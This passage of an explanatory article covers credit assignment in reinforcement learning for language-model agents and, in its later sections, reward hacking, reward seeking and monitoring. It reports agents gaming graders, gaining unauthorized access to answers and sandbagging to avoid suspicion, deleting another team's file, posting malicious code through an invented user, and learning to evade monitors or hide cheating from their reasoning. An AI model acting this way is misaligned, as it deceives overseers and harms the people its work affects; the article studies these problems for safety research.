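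With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA scored 95.7% on ALFWorld and 81.3% on WebShop, compared with 71.1% and 64.1% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 96.9% and 82.4%, compared with 73.4% and 75.4% for GRPO. Its lead over GraphGPO was 3 to 5 points on ALFWorld and less than half a point on WebShop. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, GraphHCA solved 84.0% of levels and GraphGPO solved 81.6%, although Cheng and colleagues had earlier reported 87.0% for GraphGPO. GraphHCA's calculation takes about 0.14 seconds in a training iteration of more than 200 seconds.

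### Changes in estimated value

AgentPRM trains a second model to estimate the value after each turn. According to Zhang, it turns these values into credit with temporal-difference learning and generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The temporal difference at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward received at that step. GAE adds the differences from later steps with decreasing weight:

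$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\ldots$$

$\lambda$ determines how far back credit spreads. The table applies the formula to the failed payment whose chances of success were given earlier, assuming $\gamma=1$ and perfectly accurate values.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the invoice | 0 | −0.13 | −0.60 |
| 2. Misreads the due date | 0 | −0.26 | −0.60 |
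| 3. Selects the wrong account | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| 4. Enters the amount and reference | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 5. Overlooks the wrong name | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 6. Submits the payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda=0$, the wrong account stands out, but the result depends entirely on the value model. If the estimated value before step 3 were wrongly 0.3, step 2 would get −0.3 and step 3 only −0.2. With $\lambda=1$, the estimated values of later steps cancel out, so each step gets the final reward minus the value just before it, and the first three steps look equally bad.

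The value model has to learn from the same outcomes as the agent, so it faces the same problem of noisy evidence.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a value model for search agents. During training, the program knows the correct answer to each question. After every tool call, it measures how probable that answer is to a frozen copy of the model, given everything the agent has found so far. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, the remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+0.1$. The credit for the next call is

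$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A step that halves the gap, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, always receives a credit of $\log 2\approx0.69$. A step that reduces it by the same amount from 5.1 to 5.0 receives only 0.02. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent cannot increase their total by repeating useless searches.

A search may only turn up a link to the page that matters, so TRACE also gives each call some credit for the next two. It takes a weighted average of the three changes with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose an agent has to find the town where a supplier is registered:

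| Tool call | Gap before and after | Own credit | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the supplier's website | 4 → 2 | +0.69 | +0.47 |
| Repeats the search | 2 → 2 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Opens the company register | 2 → 1 | +0.69 | −0.10 |
| Opens the page of a similarly named company | 1 → 3 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The look-ahead passes negative as well as positive scores back to earlier calls, so opening the register gets a negative score because of the mistake that followed. TRACE then adds the outcome score to the last few calls and combines the result with the usual GRPO score at a weight of 0.2.

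Tao and colleagues trained TRACE and several other methods on the same artificial search questions, with the same tools, outcome reward and starting models. The table gives the average score on four research benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The score depended on the exact formula used to assign credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed collection of documents, GRPO scored 30.0 with the smaller model. Crediting steps by the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4, and crediting them by the log-ratio gave 35.5. A look-ahead that was too long lowered the score to 28.9. These comparisons come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

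TRACE works only for tasks with a short, known answer, such as search questions, and not for software repairs across several files. The gap also differs from the current agent's chance of success. A useless search that uses the last allowed step ruins the attempt but leaves the gap unchanged, so it receives no penalty under this measure.

### Steps that the agent cites

An agent on a long task often has to summarise its history to make room for new text. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent end each summary with the numbers of the few decisive steps. The method then compares these citations across 16 attempts at the same question and multiplies the GRPO score of each cited step by a weight.

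| Attempts that cite a matching step | Weight in a success | Weight in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more successes, no failures | 2.5 | – |
| One success, no failures | 1.5 | – |
| Both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| One failure, no successes | – | 1 |
| Two or more failures, no successes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |

Two searches match if they return mostly the same documents, however the queries are worded. Steps that the agent doesn't cite keep their ordinary GRPO score.

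In 16 attempts at the invoice, the agent chooses the right account but still fails in about four, and chooses the wrong account in two or three, which usually fail. If the agent cites its choice of account in every attempt, the right choice gets no extra credit because the agent also cites it in failed attempts. The wrong choice gets an extra penalty if the agent makes it in at least two attempts and all of them fail. No weight is below 1, so a correct step in a failed attempt still gets the full penalty, and a mistake in a successful attempt still gets the full reward.

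Yin and colleagues tested the method on 83 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and trained each main method three times. SUPO, one of the baselines, also trains the agent to write summaries but gives every step the same credit. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no summaries | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| SUPO | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| Self-Credit, random steps in place of cited ones | 32.5 | 38.6 |
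| Self-Credit, no comparison across attempts | 28.9 | 41.0 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

Weighting random steps was hardly better than giving all steps equal credit, so the full method's gain depends on which steps the agent cites. But when Yin and colleagues gave extra credit to every cited step in a successful attempt, without comparing attempts, the smaller, 8-billion-parameter agent did worse than with SUPO.

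Some of the smaller agent's gain may come from searching for longer. It averaged 38 turns per question after training with Self-Credit and 13 after training with SUPO. The 32-billion-parameter agents took about 40 turns with either method, so Self-Credit's ten-point lead at that size is better evidence for the credit rule, although ten points is only about eight questions.

Yin and colleagues also checked the citations directly. BrowseComp-Plus marks the documents that contain each answer, so they could compare the cited steps with the searches that found those documents. The citations had an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 58% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. Citing every step would have scored 41% and 43%. This shows that the agents can often recognise a useful search, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise the step that caused a failure.

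### Values hidden in the trained model

The fourth approach estimates credit from a trained model. As explained earlier, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the best policy and its reference gives each action's advantage. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *From r to Q* that DPO implicitly learns such a value for every token, even though its data rank only whole responses.

In the invoice example, suppose the expected rewards after the two choices stay at 0.7 and 0.1, and training with $\beta=0.1$ finds the best policy for step 3. The value before the choice, including the penalty for moving away from the reference, is then 0.68.

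| Choice | Probability before training | Probability after training | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right account | 83.3% | 99.95% | +0.02 |
| Wrong account | 16.7% | 0.05% | −0.58 |

The original advantages were +0.1 and −0.5. The new scores are both 0.08 lower because their baseline is the trained agent's average, and the trained agent almost always chooses correctly.

Oh and colleagues call this log-ratio the progress advantage and use it to score finished trajectories. To attribute failures on Who&When, they pick the step with the lowest score. On the longer runs from hand-built agent systems, the method performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained for this task.

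Most of Oh and colleagues' other tests concern whole trajectories. Choosing one of eight attempts at each task by score rather than at random raised the average success rate on four benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. They picked the best way of combining token scores separately for each kind of task, which may inflate these gains, but they report that a single fixed rule still beat the baselines.

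The score depends on having the right reference model. In the Sokoban test described earlier, when a related base model replaced the true reference, choosing attempts by the score was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. Companies rarely release the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, but a developer training an agent would have it.

Oh and colleagues did not train an agent on these scores, but Zhang lists methods that do train on this kind of implicit credit, such as iStar. In either case, the log-ratio can only reflect what the model has already learned.

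### Checking where the credit goes

Zhang surveys 69 papers and audits 42 of them in detail. The audit records which baselines each paper used, whether the budgets were equal, and whether the paper reported uncertainty, overhead and a test without the new credit rule. Zhang does not rank the results because the experiments differ too much. By the survey's standard, a fair test switches only the credit rule on and off and keeps the model, data, optimiser and number of trajectories the same.

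HCAPO doesn't meet this standard. Tan and colleagues copied their settings from the original GiGPO experiments, but they also copied the GRPO results instead of running GRPO themselves. Even their test with the hindsight term switched off repeats the published GRPO figures exactly. Other teams got quite different results for GRPO with the same base models:

| Result | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
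|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, as cited by Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, Cheng and colleagues | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |

HCAPO leads on ALFWorld in every comparison. On WebShop, its lead with the larger model disappears when it is compared with either of the newer GRPO results. Longer training may close much of the ALFWorld gap, because the outcome-score control in the Granularity-Adaptive experiments, described earlier, came within about a point of HCAPO with the small model after up to twice as many updates.

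The tests of TRACE and Self-Credit come closer to Zhang's standard, because each team trained GRPO and its own method on the same data with the same tools. They also use harder tasks than ALFWorld and WebShop. But two agents given the same number of attempts may use different amounts of computation when one takes three times as many turns.

Both papers also contain negative results for GiGPO. In the TRACE experiments, it did worse than GRPO with both models. In the Self-Credit experiments, it beat GRPO by five points on BrowseComp-Plus with the larger Qwen model but was slightly behind with the smaller one. On GAIA, it scored 13.3% with Gemma4-E4B, far below GRPO's 34.3%. This is probably because search agents rarely see exactly the same text twice, so GiGPO finds few states to compare or groups states that only look similar. Teams also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their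 own, so these results may understate GiGPO's performance. They still show that a large gain on ALFWorld may not carry over to open-ended search.

A higher final score is only indirect evidence that a method credits the right steps. A new term can help by making updates larger, favouring short attempts or encouraging the agent to search more, even if it often rewards the wrong step. The random citations in the Self-Credit experiments and GraphHCA's switch from average to best continuations are more informative because they change only where the credit goes.

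Zhang treats value models, judges and log-ratios as proxies for credit until someone checks them against real continuations. Developers could run this check once in a test environment that allows replay, even if the method never branches. Checking 100 steps with 20 pairs of continuations each would take 4,000 partial attempts, about a fifth of the 19,200 attempts in one HCAPO training run. By the earlier calculation, 20 pairs are enough to show whether a method assigns blame to the right step when the step's effect is as large as that of the choice of account.

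## When a good outcome comes from bad steps

Ranking by outcome also rewards bad steps when an attempt succeeds, because training rewards every step in it, including detours, lucky guesses and cheating. Two of the 72 successful invoice payments contain the wrong account.

### Repaired errors and lucky guesses

These two payments succeeded despite an error because the agent noticed it on the summary page and went back. On average, GRPO still discourages choosing the wrong account, because that choice also appears in 18 failures. Even RFT, which imitates only the successes, improves the agent here. The agent picks the wrong account in one attempt out of six, but that choice appears in only one in 36 of the successful trajectories used for training. Deleting the two trajectories would also remove the only examples of how to repair the mistake.

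Accidental success is harder to correct. Suppose the payment system lists two accounts under the supplier's name, and the first is the right one 95% of the time. The agent can pick the first, or it can take one more step and look up which account is current. If nothing else goes wrong, guessing succeeds 95% of the time and looking it up always succeeds. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the agent needs

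$$n=\frac{4\times0.95\times0.05}{0.05^2}=76$$

attempts with each action. Methods that discount the reward by 5% for every step until it arrives remove the difference altogether, because the lookup is then worth $0.95\times1$, the same as the guess. A pass-or-fail reward also ignores how bad a failure is. A payment that the system rejects and a payment that goes to a stranger both earn 0.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

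A solution to a math problem can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls this a false positive. The paper compares two ways of training a reward model, which here means a model that grades solutions. Outcome supervision labels a whole solution by its final answer, while process supervision labels each step.

People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and researchers trained a process-supervised grader on the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. The grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. To test it, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem from a fixed model based on GPT-4 and checked whether the highest-scoring one had the right answer. It did for 78.2% of 500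 test problems. On newer science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, the grader chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two graders were trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. The large process-supervised grader supplied labels in place of humans. Its step labels worked best, its single verdicts on whole solutions came second, and checking the final answer came last. Final-answer checks probably did worse than whole-solution verdicts because they accept right answers reached by bad reasoning, which the large grader can reject. Step labels still did better than whole-solution verdicts from the same grader, so knowing where the mistake was also helped.

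Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results concern choosing among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that process and outcome supervision gave similar accuracy on grade school math problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the fact that the earlier study had fewer step labels. They also argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, rather than using the outcome as a stand-in for it. Process supervision also performed better in their experiments, but they did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

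### Why exploits spread

When an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, it gets credit for a task it hasn't done, whereas a lucky guess can lead to a real success. Because the score itself is wrong, averaging over more attempts reinforces the exploit.

Suppose the reward program checks only whether the payment system lists the invoice as paid, and the agent can set that status directly without sending any money. Before training, it does this in 1% of attempts. The formula for the best policy, given earlier for DPO, shows how often the agent would do this after training with $\beta=0.1$.

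| Honest attempts that succeed before training | Exploit before | Exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, and the agent can learn to avoid the failures | 1% | 1.7% |
| 60%, and the failures are pure chance | 1% | 36% |
| 1%, and the agent can learn to avoid the failures | 1% | 50% |
| None | 1% | 99.6% |

In the first row, training makes honest successes and the exploit more likely by the same factor, so the exploit hardly becomes more common. The exploit becomes the agent's main way to succeed when it has no reliable honest way, which happens more often on long tasks.

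GRPO shows the same pattern. If the agent never solves a task honestly and uses the exploit in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain only failures and have no effect on training. In most of the others, a single exploit gets a score of +2.65, and nothing else from that task is reinforced. Keeping only the groups with the most varied rewards, which prevented collapse in the RAGEN experiments, would select the groups that contain an exploit.

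As the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, an agent that learns from its own graded attempts can go beyond its demonstrators, but it is "bounded by what the reward can recognize as good".

### Exploits in current agents

The problem predates language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling instead of finishing the race. That agent had no concept of a grader, but today's models do, so *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward. Reward seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. For example, a model might consider writing code that passes only the given tests, then decide against it because a grader would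 probably notice. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behavior looks exactly as intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell such a model from one that does what its developers want. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, claiming that the grader rewards one behavior and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does more than the other of what it was taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may recognize the test.

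They applied this to two checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
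|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader would reward. On 14 coding evaluations of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, though not equally on all of them. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points, so learning to cheat also changed the model's other behavior.

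In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it, but the result shows that training on checkable outcomes doesn't always produce a reward seeker.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other developers and evaluators. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. With the agent software METR used, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any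 public model so far.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which the safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It mentions an August study in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

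These rates depend on the test. On a different benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2, which almost never cheated in most environments, and about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had only lowered the previous version's rate from 57% to 53%. peralice tested just this one prompt change, the most telling one from earlier experiments, and calls the work tentative. Still, a low rate on a recognizable test may overstate how honestly the model behaves elsewhere.

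### Scoring steps, and how agents game the scores

Scoring each step can help by penalizing a bad method even when it succeeds. A step scorer could give the agent a negative score for manually marking the invoice as paid, even if the final check passes. But when a learned model does the scoring, the agent can exploit that model's flaws too.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of the trouble to the way reinforcement learning usually combines step rewards. It credits each action with its return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones. An agent can raise the sum by adding steps that score well, even if they do nothing for the task, and a serious error is only one term among many. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step $t$ scores $r_t$, the last step is $n$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return of step $t$ is

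$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to each step that looks fine and −0.9 to the step with the wrong account, but misses the later step where the agent overlooks the name. The table leaves out discounting.

| Step | Step score | Sum | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the invoice | +0.8 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
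| 2. Reads the name and amount | +0.8 | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| 3. Selects the wrong account | −0.9 | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| 4. Enters the amount and reference | +0.8 | +2.4 | 0 |
| 5. Reviews the summary page | +0.8 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 6. Submits the payment | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the step with the wrong account has a positive return. Training compares returns with a baseline, so a positive return alone does not necessarily reinforce the error. But an agent could raise the first step's return from 3.1 to 7.1 by rereading the invoice five times at the start. Under the minimum rule, that return would stay at −0.9. The minimum rule also stops penalizing correct steps after the error, though it still penalizes those before the error.

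In practice PURE keeps the ordinary sum but first multiplies each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The lowest score gets the largest weight. With $T=0.1$, the setting used in the experiments, the wrong account in the example gets nearly all the weight.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a step scorer built from Lightman and colleagues' labels. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The scorer gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to wrong calculations, so the model learned to write plans and never solve the problem. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the best checkpoint of each run.

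| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5 |
| Final answers for all problems | 48.3 |
| Step scores with the minimum rule | 49.3 |
| The same, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The lead in the last row comes almost entirely from one small benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the three trained models are within a point of each other. The combination also came first with two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps, though by less than its lead in the table. Models trained with step scores needed only about 30% as many updates as those trained with answer-checking to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

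The minimum rule delayed gaming but did not prevent it. When training used no final answers, the model eventually learned to reply "Thank you" or nothing at all, after about 270 updates in one run. The scorer reads a response from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. Adding final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because an empty reply never matches the right answer.

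But the answer check also had a flaw. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The check accepted them, the step scorer didn't give them low scores, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the model then produced kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

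Step scores also require someone to decide which methods are acceptable, and a scorer trained on human labels may penalize a sound method that the labellers did not know. Learning from outcomes is attractive partly because it can reward such methods.

### Monitors and the agent's reasoning

Developers can also keep the outcome reward and add a penalty whenever a monitor catches a violation. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives this creates. Training favors a violation if it earns more than honest work even after the expected penalty. If honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, the violation always passes the check, and the monitor catches it with probability $q$ and subtracts $c$, the condition is

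$$1-qc>p$$

With $p=0.6$ and $c=1$, the monitor has to catch at least 40% of violations to remove the incentive to commit them. If honest attempts never succeed, it has to catch every violation. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, but an honest agent also loses more from each false alarm.

An average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the agent has two ways to cheat and uses them equally often, and the monitor catches one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The monitor catches half of all violations, so cheating earns an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for honest work. But the first method earns 0.1 on average and the second earns 0.9, so training drives out the first and reinforces the second. Baum therefore expects more training to make an agent better at evading its monitor, and considers better monitors helpful but not a solution. The argument is theoretical and includes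 no estimate of how often this happens.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch plans that the actions alone don't reveal. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took final actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any such text. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's measurement of Claude Opus 4.8's internal states, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

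Using the monitor's verdict as a reward makes the reasoning less informative. An agent penalized for writing about cheating can either stop cheating or stop writing about it, and the monitor's score improves equally in both cases. The reasoning can become misleading even if no judge reads it. If the agent justifies a forbidden shortcut in its reasoning and the shortcut works, GRPO reinforces the justification along with the action. Baum calls the result motivated reasoning.

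### Overseeing agents that pass their checks

An outcome score shows only that a task passed its check, so an agent can score well using an unacceptable method. If the score improves after further training, the agent may be doing better work, exploiting the check more effectively, or both.

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, described this as a central danger. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project and invented a second user to win over its maintainer. The test shows how far an agent may go to complete a task, but not which part of its training caused this behavior. Christiano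 also warned that models notice when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

The low cheating rates of the newest models are evidence that developers can reduce the problem, though Gray Swan's figures don't show whether better graders were the reason. The mathematics experiments are more direct evidence, since final answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to stop one kind of gaming. Christiano also expects better graders to help for the next few model generations, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping an AI far more capable than people under control. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether graders can keep up with the agents they grade.

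Successful attempts also need their own review, because failure attribution examines only failures and would miss the invoices the agent manually marked as paid. If 1 in 36 successful payments contains the wrong account, a reviewer has to read 107 successes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such payment. For an exploit that occurs in 0.8% of successes, the reviewer has to read 373. Those 373 reviews would take nearly 170 hours if each takes as long as the expert labelling of failures described earlier.

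Automated monitors can cover more attempts, but once a developer trains against a monitor, a lack of flags is no longer independent evidence that the agent behaved well. Developers can preserve that evidence by keeping some checks out of the reward. If those checks reveal a problem, the developer still has to find out what in training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this that measures how much each training pressure makes a trait such as cheating more or less common.
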